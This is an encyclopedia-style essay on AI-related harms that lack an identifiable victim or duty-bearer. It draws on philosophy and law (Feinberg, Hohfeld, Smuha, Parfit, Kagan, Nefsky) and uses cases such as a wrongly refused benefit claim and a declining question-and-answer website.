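# AI harms without an identifiable victim or duty-bearer

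## What a harm, a victim and a duty-bearer are

Some harms that researchers attribute to artificial intelligence (AI) have no identifiable victim, meaning that nobody can name a particular person or group that the harm made worse off or wronged. Some also lack a duty-bearer, a person or body that had a duty to prevent the harm or has one to repair it. Examples include poorer public knowledge, weaker courts and similar institutions, and a gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Regulators and companies sometimes have to decide whether such harms deserve more or less attention than deaths, fraud or discrimination.

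Two invented cases mark the ends of the range. In the first, a woman applies for housing benefit. The agency's automated system misreads her income and refuses her, and an official with a long queue of files signs the refusal without checking it. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), a study of AI and European law, Nathalie Smuha warns that officials may lack the knowledge to judge a system's output, and that a backlog makes a thorough check look like needless delay. The woman has lost money she was legally entitled to, and the agency owed her a correct decision.

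The other case concerns a public website where programmers have for years answered one another's questions for free. Its contributors move to AI assistants. Each gets faster answers in a private chat and breaks no promise by leaving. New solutions stop appearing on the open web, old ones go out of date, and a student who has never heard of the site finds less when she searches. Something has got worse, but it is much harder to say who has been harmed or who should have prevented it.

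### Harm as a setback to an interest

The usual starting point is *Harm and Self-Interest*, by the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. He adopts an analysis on which to harm a person is to thwart one of her interests, and she has an interest in a thing when she stands to gain or lose by what becomes of it. Health and enough money to live on are what he calls welfare interests, the means people need whatever else they want. The benefit applicant has plainly had one of these interests thwarted.

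Feelings do not settle whether someone has been harmed. Marvin Henberg notes in *Taming the Beast*, where he reviews Feinberg's later book *Harm to Others*, that a person's reputation can suffer without his knowledge, so a victim may never notice a harm. Nor does a strong wish create an interest. Feinberg's example is a football fan with no money on the match, who may want the victory intensely but in most cases has no stake in it and is not harmed by the defeat. The same is true of a citizen who would merely be sorry to see the question-and-answer site disappear. To show that the site's decline harms the public, one has to identify a stake that the public has in it.

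Writers disagree about whether a harm has to be somebody's fault. Feinberg says that only human beings can invade an interest, so an earthquake does harm in the ordinary sense but not in the sense that concerns the law. Smuha follows him and defines harm as a *wrongful* setback to an interest. Stephen Perry's *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003) argues instead that an act that damages another person's interests harms that person whether or not it was faulty or violated a right, and that fault matters only for blame and legal liability. The choice of definition matters a great deal for harms that lack a culprit. If a harm must be wrongful, the withering website is excluded before anyone has weighed the loss. Perry's wider definition includes it, as a fair comparison requires.

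### Worse off than what?

A setback is relative to a baseline, which is what we compare with the actual situation to decide whether anybody is worse off. There are at least three possible baselines.

Perry prefers a test on which a person suffers harm if her interests are worse served than they were before the act. Feinberg prefers to ask how she would have fared without the act. In an example of Feinberg's that Perry discusses, a kidnapper keeps a model from a beauty contest in which she would have won a million dollars. She is no poorer than she was the day before, but she is much poorer than she would have been. A benefit applicant who has never drawn the benefit is in the same position.

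Feinberg's counterfactual test also has awkward results. If a careless taxi driver breaks his passenger's leg, and the passenger therefore misses a flight that crashes and kills everyone on board, the driver seems to have done him no harm, because the passenger would otherwise have died. Perry adds a real case in which two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Under the test, neither person who set a fire harmed the owner, because the house would have burned down without that person's fire.

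The third candidate is what ought to have happened. If a negligent doctor improves her patient's health, but by less than she should have, he is still better off than before and than if she had done nothing, so only a comparison with proper treatment shows a harm.

Whether anyone was harmed in the website case depends almost entirely on the choice of comparison, so two people can agree on every fact about the site and still disagree. The public has fewer new, openly available answers than it had ten years earlier. Compared with a world without AI assistants, the result is mixed, because people would have kept the site but lost the quick private answers. Whether that gain cancels the loss depends on whether interests add up to a single total, which Feinberg believes and Perry denies. Removing a single assistant while leaving its rivals in place changes very little, as with the two fires. A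 comparison with what ought to have happened requires an account of what the public had a right to expect.

### Why a claim right needs two parties

Lawyers and philosophers often explain the wrong in a harm through a claim right, a right that consists in another party's duty to its holder. The analysis goes back to the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1919), in *Hohfeld on Rights*, who called duty the "invariable correlative" of a right in the strict sense. If X has a right that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty to X to stay off it, and these are two descriptions of one relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* defines A as having a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. For example, an employee's right to her wages consists in her employer's duty to pay her. Some claims bind more than one party, such as a child's right against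 abuse, which puts a duty on every other person.

In *Rethinking moral claim rights*, Laura Valentini (2023) distinguishes the holder of a claim, to whom a duty is owed, from someone who merely benefits when another person does his duty. If I can easily help an elderly woman across the road, I ought to, but most people would deny that she has a right to my help in the way that a baker has a right to payment for his rolls. Valentini tells the cases apart by asking whether a breach would wrong somebody in particular or would simply be wrong. She also holds that a claim right requires a duty-bearer, and that the duty-bearer must be an agent, which can be a state or another organised body.

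So a claim right needs both a holder and a duty-bearer. In the benefit case, these are the applicant and the agency. The student who searches in vain is an identifiable person, but it is hard to find anyone who owed her a lively website. The programmers who left it had what Hohfeld calls a privilege, meaning that they had no duty to stay and nobody had a right that they stay. If a legislature required AI companies to help maintain public knowledge, the companies would have a duty, but it might not be owed to anyone in particular.

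Valentini herself doubts that "claim right" picks out a single moral position, and she suggests that moral philosophers either drop the term or find another use for it. She does not challenge its legal use, and in law the absence of a claimant has direct effects. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclose to investors. According to the paper, harms to the general public rarely give any individual a claim against the company, so the company may never disclose them. Its hypothesis was that companies disclose a harm to AI's subjects when somebody could make them pay for it, and the findings only partly support this.

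### Individual, collective and societal harm

Smuha divides AI harms into individual, collective and societal harms, according to whose interest suffers. Suppose a police force uses a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. A man who is discriminated against as a result suffers an individual harm. The similar harms to all the people of colour whom the system scans add up to a collective harm, even if those people are strangers to one another. Everyone in the country, whatever their colour and whether or not the system scans them, also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Smuha calls damage to that interest societal harm, and argues that it goes beyond the sum of the harms to individuals.

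That last step can be challenged. If everyone has an interest in living among equals, one could say that there are simply many more individual victims, each with a small loss. Jun-E Tan, writing on a blog of the London School of Economics, thinks the distinction between collective and societal harm needs clarifying and proposes a different one. She pictures society as a network in which individual and collective harms damage the dots, and societal harm damages the lines between them, including lines between people whom no AI system has touched. Her example is the hostility that grows between groups when recommendation systems show them different accounts of climate change. The picture makes the distinction sharper, but it fits some of Smuha's cases better than others. Distrust between neighbours is damage to a line, but a court that can no longer explain its decisions is harder to describe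 that way.

Another option is to expand the list of victims. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) observes that human rights conventions classify victims mainly by group identity or legal status and typically leave out abstract social goods. Its own list includes institutions and "abstract normative constructs". A longer list allows the loss to be recorded, but it doesn't add anyone who could hold a claim or give one up.

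Officials can also describe a harm in a way that hides its victim. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI policy documents in North Carolina, reports that the state's law on AI-generated sexual images specifies both the offender and the person depicted, who can sue. By contrast, in a recommendation about benefits, officials warn that AI could "compromise the integrity of benefits eligibility determinations" but mention neither a victim nor a wrongdoer. A wrong determination still affects someone, who may be left without rent money.

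### Unknown and absent

The benefits example shows why it helps to distinguish a victim whom nobody has identified from a victim who does not exist, and likewise for duty-bearers. An audit could find the applicants whom a biased hiring tool rejects, but if a court loses accountability and still gives only correct judgments, there is no individual victim to find. Victims and duty-bearers can each be identified, unidentified or nonexistent, which gives nine combinations, each illustrated below.

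| | Duty-bearer known | Duty-bearer exists but is unknown | No duty-bearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Victim known** | An agency's system wrongly refuses a woman a benefit | A woman finds a sexual deepfake of herself, and nobody can trace its maker | An illustrator loses her clients to image generators; each client was free to go |
| **Victims exist but are unknown** | An employer's biased screening tool rejects applicants who never learn why | A hidden group uses AI profiling to mislead voters, and nobody knows which ones | Many firms each automate a few junior tasks, and some graduates miss jobs that nobody owed them |
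| **No individual victim** | A court adopts an opaque system; its judgments are correct, but the judges cannot explain them | An untraceable sender floods a public consultation with machine-written comments | A question-and-answer site withers as its users turn to AI assistants |

Better information can move a case out of the middle row or the middle column. Logs, audits and a right to see how an agency uses AI all help with these cases, and Smuha recommends such measures. They help much less with cases in the last row or the last column.

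Some placements are open to dispute. If a particular student would certainly have found her answer on the website, she is an unknown victim and the case moves up a row. If there is no fact about who would have written what, there is no particular victim to find. The last column depends partly on law, because legislatures can create duty-bearers. *Between Niti and Nyaya* describes a North Carolina bill that would make a professional who uses an AI product solely responsible to the client for its errors and would shield the developer. A similar law could make someone responsible for the website or for the graduates. Smuha observes that where many organisations run interconnected systems, there may be no single cause to find. In such a case somebody would have to assign the duty, because no investigation would discover it.

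### Five tests for ranking such harms

A conception of harm is an account of what makes something a harm and how large the harm is. There are several competing conceptions. A conception should pass five tests if it is to rank the bottom right-hand corner of the table against the top left-hand corner. Three of the tests address weaknesses that Smuha finds in legal remedies that depend on individuals.

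1. It registers the loss, even when no one has noticed it or could prove it in court. Smuha calls the legal version of this difficulty the knowledge gap problem: AI systems are often so opaque that the people they harm do not find out.

2. It gives the loss a size. Here the obstacle is what Smuha calls the threshold problem, in which the harm to each person is too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit while the harm to society may be great. A conception that rounds every small effect down to nothing will get the total wrong.

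3. It makes the loss comparable with deaths or discrimination. An exact rate of exchange is more than anyone needs, but a regulator who can pay for only one of two programmes learns nothing from hearing that each harm is serious in its own category.

4. The consent of users does not silence it. A person who holds a claim can normally waive it, as a landowner does by inviting a neighbour in, but she can waive only her own. Smuha's egocentrism problem arises when people accept a practice for the sake of some personal gain and the cost reaches others who accepted nothing. Data from one person, for instance, can help a company to target another.

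5. It points to someone who should act. This need not be the culprit. Feinberg argued that a bystander who could safely save a drowning man and does not has harmed him, although the bystander had no part in his falling in.

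## How a harm comes to have no identifiable victim

A harm can lack an identifiable victim for at least five reasons. The loss may be spread too thinly for anyone to notice, or it may fall on people whom nobody can identify. It may damage something that people can only enjoy together. It may affect only people who would never have been born if things had gone better. Finally, people may get used to the loss. Several of these can happen at once, as they probably do with the question-and-answer website. Whether the victims are merely unidentified or do not exist depends on which of these reasons apply.

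### A loss too thin to notice

Suppose that a million people use an AI assistant and each gains 10 units of well-being from it. Each person's use also reduces every other person's well-being by 0.00002 units, perhaps because she stops posting answers that others could have read. Her use therefore lowers the combined well-being of the 999,999 others by about 20 units, and their combined use lowers hers by about 20. Everyone gains 10 units, loses about 20 and ends up about 10 units worse off than if nobody had used the assistant.

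No single act had an effect that anyone could feel. Users also have no self-interested reason to stop, because a user who gives up the assistant loses her 10 units and still bears the 20 that the others impose. The total falls from the first user onward, since each user gains 10 units and takes 20 from other people. But the assistant looks like a success at first, because until about half a million people have joined, every user is better off than she would have been without it, and only people who have not joined are worse off.

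Feinberg uses the term "accumulative harm" for cases where many people's actions together harm somebody, although no single person's action is enough to cause the harm (Kernohan 1995, *Rights against Polluters*). The standard example is car exhaust, since one car does not emit enough to hurt anyone but a city full of cars can make the air unhealthy. Smuha thinks AI's harm to society usually has this form, because it tends to come from a widespread or repeated practice.

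One may doubt whether 0.00002 units is a loss at all. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, discusses a simplified version of a case by Derek Parfit. A very large number of torturers each press a button once, and each press raises the voltage applied to a victim by an equal, tiny step, until it reaches a thousand volts and he is in excruciating pain. The victim cannot tell any step from the one before, so it seems that no torturer hurts him. Spiekermann explains that "feels the same as" does not carry over from step to step, just as each colour patch in a row can look identical to its neighbour while the two ends look different. He also distinguishes the physical impact, which rises with every press, from the harm, which may not rise with every press if only felt pain counts as harm.

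Most of the losses that people attribute to AI, unlike pain, can occur without anyone noticing them. Shrader-Frechette (1987) criticises Parfit's arguments for imperceptible harms partly because they treat pain as the model for all harm. Money is a better comparison. If a programmer diverts one cent from each of a million accounts, the account holders together lose 10,000 dollars, even if none of them notices. If harm is a setback to an interest, poorer public information can harm many people slightly in the same way.

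Counting every such loss has a drawback. Liberals often hold that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, and Holtug (2002) objects in *The harm principle* that this principle protects liberty too weakly if any negative effect on a person counts as harm. His objection is a good reason not to ban each act that makes somebody 0.00002 units worse off, but a much weaker reason to leave those losses out when adding up the effects of a million such acts.

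Victims are easier to identify in this example than in real cases, because everyone ends up 10 units worse off and any user could be named. If the loss stays at 20 units but the gain varies from person to person between 0 and 40, users who gain less than 20 are worse off on balance and those who gain more are better off. Some users are still harmed, but nobody can identify them because nobody can measure who is in which group.

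The figures are also invented, and the result depends on them. If each person's use harmed the others by 0.000005 units instead, everyone would end up 5 units ahead. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) does not assume that repeated use is harmful. It argues that safety researchers overlook harms that build up through daily use because they focus on catastrophes and identifiable incidents. It also suggests that chatbots with a lasting memory of their users may tighten feedback loops like those on social media, but it offers these as mechanisms to investigate.

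### Victims known only as a number

When the US government began using ID.me, a facial identification service, for unemployment benefits, the software did not recognise a man called Bill Baine. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) describes how he tried to get a video appointment, but the screen showed a wait of 2 hours and 47 minutes that never changed, even over weeks. He went without benefits for months, until a journalist guessed that his internet connection was the problem and suggested he try a library in another town.

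Baine is an identifiable victim. But the number of people receiving benefits fell by 40% in the three weeks after ID.me was introduced. Some of those who stopped receiving benefits were presumably fraudsters, and it is unclear how many were people in Baine's position whose cases no journalist reported.

Sometimes victims know they have been harmed but cannot show that AI was the cause. Suppose that telephone fraudsters rob 100 pensioners a year in a city, and that the figure rises to 130 after a company releases a voice-cloning tool without safeguards. If the tool added 30 victims to the usual 100, the chance that any one of the 130 would not have been robbed without it is 30 in 130, or about 23%. A court that requires a probability above 50% would reject all 130 claims against the company, although 30 of them are sound. No claim would succeed until the number of victims passed 200. Every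 claim would then succeed, including those of the 100 pensioners whom the fraudsters would have robbed anyway. *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability* (1983), which studies the problem in a theoretical model, warns that a threshold of this kind may reduce the burden of liability and so worsen behaviour.

Even before they are harmed, the pensioners cannot easily sue on the ground that the tool has put them at greater risk. Lin (2006) explains in *The Unifying Role of Harm in Environmental Law* that tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries, traditionally gave no remedy for the threat of future harm.

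Recordings of the calls might allow an investigator to identify the 30 additional victims. They might also show that the tool harmed more than 30 people. Fraudsters with a new tool may ring different people, in which case the tool has cost up to 130 pensioners their savings and spared up to 100 others. The statistics give the net change, which can be much smaller than the number of people who are worse off.

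### Why the people who lose do not complain

The tests above drew on Smuha's three obstacles to legal complaint, which also explain how victims like these go unidentified. She notes that often only the person whose right an AI system has breached can invoke it, so a complaint depends on that person acting.

The knowledge gap persists after people find out that a system has harmed them, because they still have to demonstrate the harm and prove that the system caused it. The pensioners fail at this step. Delay makes proof harder, and Smuha expects societal harm to appear long after the system is used. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists the knowledge gap and the accumulative nature of such harm among the sources of systemic risk.

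The threshold problem remains even when the facts are clear. If one user of the million-person assistant sued another, the claim would be for 0.00002 units. Lawyers can pool small claims in a class action, but here every claimant would also be a defendant. If the company behind the assistant were legally liable for all the harm, each user would have a claim large enough to be worth bringing. The size of a claim therefore depends partly on who counts as having caused the harm.

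A person's consent blocks other people's complaints as well as her own. Smuha points out that someone who waives a protection for personal gain also undermines anyone who would have invoked it on her behalf. Privacy notices are often unreadable, so her consent may not mean much, but even fully informed consent does not protect the other people with a stake in an election that a campaign manipulates using her data.

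These obstacles are separate, so removing one may achieve little. If every user of the assistant saw the full accounts, the knowledge gap would close, but each user would still do better by carrying on. Better records would help the pensioners far more than the users.

### Damage to something shared

Suppose a city installs facial recognition cameras in its public squares. A woman who rarely leaves her flat never passes one, and the system holds no data about her. The cameras still change the city she lives in. Thomas and Bartolo argue that under widespread surveillance people may censor themselves and become less willing to press for social change. They quote the writer Maciej Ceglowski, who says this kind of background privacy is "not a property of people, or of their data". Smuha similarly argues that even people who never go to court have an interest in the courts' integrity.

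One could in principle compensate a single user of the assistant for the 20 units she loses and leave the other users to bear their own losses. But nobody can restore a shared good such as open public debate to one resident alone, and no resident can give it up on behalf of the others. One could name the whole city as the victim, but then every resident would have the same complaint.

Pollution that is both accumulative and public is hard to explain as a violation of claim rights. Kernohan concludes that several leading theories of rights cannot justify protecting people from it. The difficulty is clearest in H. L. A. Hart's will theory, which holds that a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. No single resident has such control when everyone shares the air. Kernohan recommends that regulators set rights aside here and aim to prevent harm to people's interests.

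Whether there is a victim is hardest to decide when nothing goes wrong for anyone in particular. In the earlier example of the court, an opaque system produces only correct judgments, but the judges cannot explain them. A resident who never goes to court faces no greater risk of an unjust verdict than before. The only change for her is that officials now hold power over her that they cannot account for. If she has an interest in not being subject to such power, then she and every other resident are victims. Otherwise there is no victim, and any remaining objection must rest on the value of accountable courts in itself.

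### People who would not otherwise exist

The argument that some harmful choices are worse for nobody is known as the non-identity problem. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* explains it by comparing two cases. In one, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands. His negligence has obvious victims, even though none of them was alive when he failed to check, because the same people would have been born if he had.

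In the other case, a community chooses between two energy policies, both safe for two hundred years. It picks the riskier one, which allows a slightly higher standard of living in the meantime, and a similar catastrophe follows. This time the choice also affects who is born. Under different policies, people marry different partners or conceive at different times, and a child conceived at another time comes from a different egg and sperm and so is a different child. Even a small change can have this effect. Parfit's example is the British miners' strike of 1974, which changed the timing of thousands of conceptions by making television close down an hour early. After two centuries, nobody alive would have been born under the safer policy. If the victims of the catastrophe have lives worth living, none of them can say that the choice made them worse off.

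Suppose a country stops paying for archives and basic research because AI systems answer most questions well enough. Its people live slightly better for two hundred years, and then much worse, because errors have piled up and nobody has the records to correct them. The people who suffer owe their existence to the decision, because AI systems that alter where people work and whom they meet should also affect who is conceived.

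The argument does not apply to people conceived before the change. They can still say that they would have been better off without it, so harms that arrive in the next few decades will have many identifiable victims. A child born some years after AI assistants became common is a doubtful case, because she very probably would not exist without them. The argument is certain to apply fully only to harms that take generations to arrive.

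Some philosophers conclude that such choices are not wrong because they wrong nobody. Parfit denies that a wrong requires a victim, and tests this with two medical programmes, only one of which the state can afford. One would treat pregnant women for a condition that disables the child they are carrying. The other would find women with a temporary condition that has the same effect and advise them to wait two months before conceiving. Either programme would result in 1,000 children a year being born healthy instead of disabled. If the state cancels the treatment, 1,000 people a year can truthfully complain that they would otherwise have been healthy. If it cancels the advice, nobody can, because the parents would have had different children if they had waited. Parfit is inclined to judge the two programmes equally worthwhile. If that is right, a harm is not less serious because it has no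 victim.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* reviews the alternatives. David Boonin accepts that these choices are not wrong. He thinks people feel otherwise because they confuse these unusual cases with ordinary ones, in which a poor quality of life does show that somebody has become worse off. The entry replies that philosophers have clearly understood the distinction since Parfit and still consider it wrong to deplete the resources of future generations. Others drop the requirement of a victim and judge a future by its total well-being, but then a vast population with lives barely worth living could count as better than a smaller, very happy one. A third group keeps the requirement and argues that a choice can harm or wrong a person without making her worse off.

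Courts have faced similar questions in "wrongful life" suits, in which a child born with a serious genetic disorder sues doctors who failed to warn the parents. Most courts have rejected these claims because the child would not have existed without the negligence.

### Getting used to it

People also fail to notice a harm once it becomes normal. Thomas and Bartolo list the growing time the public spends on hold with automated bureaucracies among the wider harms of systems like ID.me. If this goes on for fifteen years, a man who remembers officials answering the telephone will still be annoyed, but his younger sister, making her first claim, will think nothing of waiting three weeks for a machine to approve it.

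Whether the sister has suffered a harm depends on the baseline. *What it means for an event to harm* defends an account in which the baseline is a person's own past. On that account, the brother has suffered a harm and the sister has not, and once everyone who remembers the old service has died, there are no victims left, although the service is as bad as ever. Tahzib's *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle* quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who also counts it as harm to deny a person what is due to him. If claimants are due an answer from a human being, both siblings are victims.

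Somebody then has to decide what people are due, and the answer may change with people's expectations. Lin defines harm in environmental law as a setback to human interests that community norms have deemed significant. On this definition, a community that has got used to waiting might no longer be harmed by it. Lin also ties significance to human autonomy, however, so a critic can appeal to something besides current opinion. In a book about culture, Kernohan describes a deeper form of the problem. He argues that an oppressive culture spreads false assumptions about who is entitled to what, and that the resulting harm is "diffuse, insidious, and unnoticed". If people come to believe after years of automated refusals that nobody owes them an explanation, they lose a belief they would need in order to object.

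Not all adaptation hides a loss. Most people who once knew a dozen telephone numbers by heart no longer do, and they are hardly worse off. Where there is a real loss, it still has victims after people get used to it. The brother is still worse off after he stops minding, and the sister is worse off than she would have been if the old service had survived, provided that she would still have been born.

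### Does it all come down to individuals?

A reductionist would repeat the earlier objection to Smuha's idea of societal harm, that it is only a large number of individual harms. On this view, the decline of a court is bad only if it affects someone's life, and the harm is then the sum of the losses to the people affected, with no further harm to society.

The reductionist is right about thin losses and statistical victims. A million users of the assistant each lose 10 units, which adds up to the total loss of 10 million. The harm can seem to exceed the sum only if one rounds each loss of 0.00002 down to zero before adding.

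The reply also largely holds for shared goods, since each citizen has an interest in them. But one cannot calculate each person's loss separately. A resident benefits more from a court that others also trust than from one that she alone trusts, so her loss depends on what has happened to everyone else. Even if every part of the harm falls on some individual, an agency that studied individuals one at a time would miss much of it.

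The non-identity problem forces the reductionist to choose between two claims that usually go together: that everything that matters happens in the lives of individuals, and that every harm makes some particular person worse off than she would have been. The choice of the risky policy is compatible with the first claim, since the people who suffer the catastrophe do so in their own lives. To keep the second, the reductionist has to accept that the choice harmed nobody, which few people who think about the case are willing to say.

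American law builds a version of the reductionist view into its rules on who may sue. In a case from 2000 that Lin discusses, environmental groups sued the company Laidlaw for discharging more pollution into a river than its permit allowed. The trial court had found no proof of harm to the environment. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed anyway, because the rule required injury to the plaintiffs, who had used the river less because they believed it was polluted. The same rule could exclude a case in which the damage to a river was severe but nobody had changed their plans. Lin adds that the government could surely have prosecuted Laidlaw's violations even if the Court had turned the plaintiffs away.

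## How a harm comes to have no duty-bearer

In the Laidlaw case everyone knew who had polluted the river, but often nobody knows who caused a harm that people attribute to AI. Many people may each have contributed a little, the system may have behaved in a way that none of its makers foresaw, or each company may reply that its rivals would have done the same. Under several of these explanations nobody is to blame, but somebody still ought to pay for the harm or put it right.

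### Many hands

*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Smuha finds the same problem in AI at three levels: the components of a system, the organisation that uses it, and the network of organisations around it.

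All three could appear in the case of the woman who was refused housing benefit. Suppose one company supplied the software that reads payslips, another supplied the payroll records, and the error arises only when the software and records are used together. Inside the benefits agency, one manager bought the system and another set each official's daily quota of files. Because of the refusal, the woman misses a rent payment, a credit agency records it, and a letting company's software rejects her application for another flat.

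Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that we can pursue individual responsibility much further than people usually assume. On his account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The official who signed the refusal might plead both excuses, because she could not judge the system's output and had a long queue of files. But ignorance does not excuse her if it was negligent, and officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked the choices they had. The manager who set the daily quota can be responsible without having foreseen this particular refusal, because he should have known that hurried officials would miss errors of this kind. Thompson also recommends describing outcomes narrowly. Even if nobody is responsible for the failure of the benefits system, one identifiable person decided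 to allow four minutes per file.

He concedes that the search has a limit, because in oil spills and financial crises the damage can exceed the sum of the individual faults, even after everyone has been fairly blamed.

The woman still has someone to turn to, because the agency owed her a correct decision whoever made the mistake. Thompson notes that a state can fine an organisation whether or not philosophers count it as a moral agent. Having many hands inside one organisation therefore makes the culprit hard to identify, but the organisation still bears the duty. The difficulty is greater when several organisations are involved. No single body includes the payroll company, the agency, the credit agency and the letting company, and if Valentini is right that a duty-bearer must be an agent, a loose network cannot bear a duty.

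### When no single act seems to matter

Everyone in the benefits case did something that affected the result. A programmer who leaves the question-and-answer website, by contrast, can claim that her departure makes no difference, since the site will survive or close regardless.

This defence would also excuse Parfit's torturers, none of whom makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. In the version the New Statesman quotes, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that turns the switch once on the instruments of a thousand victims. If each torturer had instead given one victim all thousand turns, the victims would have suffered just as much, and each torturer would plainly have done something terrible. The inefficacy argument, as Gunnemyr states it in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (2021), holds that if an act makes no difference to an outcome, the outcome gives nobody a reason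 to refrain from the act. If this argument is sound, the victims' pain gives no torturer a reason not to press the button, and the loss to public knowledge gives the programmer no reason to stay.

The best-known reply appeals to probabilities. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defends consequentialism, the view that results alone make acts right or wrong, and argues that a small chance of doing great harm is enough to condemn an act. Suppose the website closes when its 100,000th contributor leaves, and the public loses 2,000,000 units of well-being as a result. If a programmer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the closure, the expected harm of her leaving is 2,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 20 units. This equals the harm each person's use did to others in the million-user example, and the 10 units she gains from the assistant do not justify it.

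The order in which people leave does not matter. If 130,000 people leave, the site would have closed even if the 100,000th had stayed, because the next person to leave would have taken that place. If exactly 100,000 leave, the site would have survived had any one of them stayed. So the programmer has to estimate the chance that exactly 99,999 others will leave. The chance is 1 in 100,000 if she thinks every number from 0 to 99,999 is equally likely. If she thinks every number from 0 to 199,999 is equally likely, the chance halves and the expected harm falls to 10 units, which only equals her gain.

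Kagan's main example depends less on such guesses. A butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold about 25. A customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so each purchase adds one chicken to the butcher's orders in expectation. The result is the same if the crates hold 50 or 144. A website closes only once, so there is no series of thresholds to average over.

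The torturers seem to escape this reasoning, because no press of a button triggers anything that a victim can feel. Kagan denies that such a case is possible. Suppose someone asks a victim whether he is in pain, before the first press and after each one. At first he says no. If no press ever changed how he felt, he would still say no after the thousandth, when he is in agony. At least one press must therefore change how he feels, and every torturer risks making that press.

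Asker (2023) reports in *The problem of collective impact* that the philosopher Julia Nefsky rejects this argument, and that the dispute involves vague boundaries and how far we can trust people's reports of their own experience. The dispute matters less for AI, because most of the losses at issue can occur without anyone feeling them.

### What the programmer knows

Kagan's arithmetic depends on the programmer's ignorance. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would raise the next print run to 25,000 only if he sold more than 18,000. By Kagan's reasoning, buying a shirt should lead Richard to print about one more. But a customer who knows these facts knows that sales have virtually no chance of reaching 18,001, so the expected effect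 of buying a shirt is close to zero.

The same could be true of the website. If records show that 30,000 to 40,000 contributors leave in a normal year, and that the site can survive the loss of 99,999, the chance that one departure will close it might be one in a billion. The expected loss is then 0.002 units, and the programmer should take her 10. Kagan accepts this reasoning. He imagines a society of chicken-eaters who phone to tell him exactly how many birds the shop will sell that day, and he agrees that he may then buy one if it makes no difference. But he thinks we rarely have such information. Budolfson thinks we usually have something close to it, because supply chains reliably contain enough slack to absorb one customer's choice.

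Knowing more does not always excuse a person. If the programmer learns that between 95,000 and 104,999 others will leave, and has no reason to favour any number in that range, the chance that her leaving closes the site rises to 1 in 10,000, and the expected loss from her leaving is 200 units.

*When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) also replies that the strongest reasons for thinking that one person need not bother, including Budolfson's buffers, are equally reasons for thinking that the group need not bother. If 35,000 contributors leave and the site stays open, then as far as closure is concerned they did no harm together either, so there is no difference between individual and group harm to explain.

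That reply does not help with the opposite case, in which 500,000 contributors leave and the site would have survived only if 400,001 of them had stayed. Together they destroyed the site, but none of them could have saved it alone. AI assistants may be closer to this case, since the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. A programmer in this position has no reason to stay based on expected value, although by the same standard what she and the others did together was wrong.

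### Helping without making the difference

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, agrees with Budolfson that the chance of making a difference can be negligible, but she denies that an act with no such chance is useless. Many people who vote in a large election think their ballot contributes to the result, though they do not expect it to decide the result, and Nefsky thinks they are right.

She needs to distinguish acts that help from acts that merely play a part. In her account, an act can help to bring about an outcome if the outcome is still open and might fail to come about at least partly because too few people act in that way. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, retells her example of a driver who feeds a parking meter that already covers her until six o'clock, after which parking is free. The police see a time past six and don't ticket her, so her coins play a part in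 the result, but they were superfluous because she was never at risk of a ticket for having paid too little.

On this view, a programmer who keeps posting answers helps the website as long as its survival is in doubt and depends partly on contributors. Her posts no longer help once its closure is certain, so the duty to protect a shared good can lapse just as the loss becomes unavoidable. Nefsky also believes that the duty is imperfect, Kant's term for a duty that leaves its holder some choice about when to act on it. Someone who ought to drive less because of climate change must refrain often enough, but no particular drive need be wrong. Similarly, a programmer doesn't breach her duty by asking an assistant one question, but she may have failed in it if she relies on publicly shared answers for ten years and never contributes any. Such a duty is hard to enforce because no single act can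 be identified as the breach.

Both of Nefsky's critics think she claims too much for her account. Fanciullo takes Parfit's case of 10,000 people who each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for 10,000 thirsty people in the desert, so that each pint gives every thirsty person one more drop. Nefsky says that pouring in your pint can help. Fanciullo then replaces the other donors with one machine that will release either 9,999 pints or none. Adding a pint now looks pointless, yet her conditions for helping still seem to hold. She could answer that a machine does not act, so if there were too little water, a lack of *acts* would not be the cause. He replies that your reason to pour would then disappear if 9,999 separate machines replaced the people, even if each machine were exactly as likely to contribute as the person it replaced. Asker objects that Nefsky wants a reason that covers the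 whole range of real cases and is too weighty for minor convenience to override, and that helping does not supply one. This objection matters for AI assistants because convenience is what draws people to them.

### Systems that nobody foresaw

In the cases so far, people knew roughly what they were doing. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a different problem, which he called a responsibility gap. We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can control or predict what it does. If a system's behaviour comes from what it has learned in use, it may be that nobody controlled or foresaw it well enough to deserve blame.

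A hypothetical news app chooses stories by learning from its readers' clicks. In one town, a false rumour about the water supply keeps people reading, so the system shows it to everyone. The engineers wrote no rule about rumours, the editors never saw the story, and the readers only clicked. Complete records might reveal a careless person in the benefits case, but here there may not be one.

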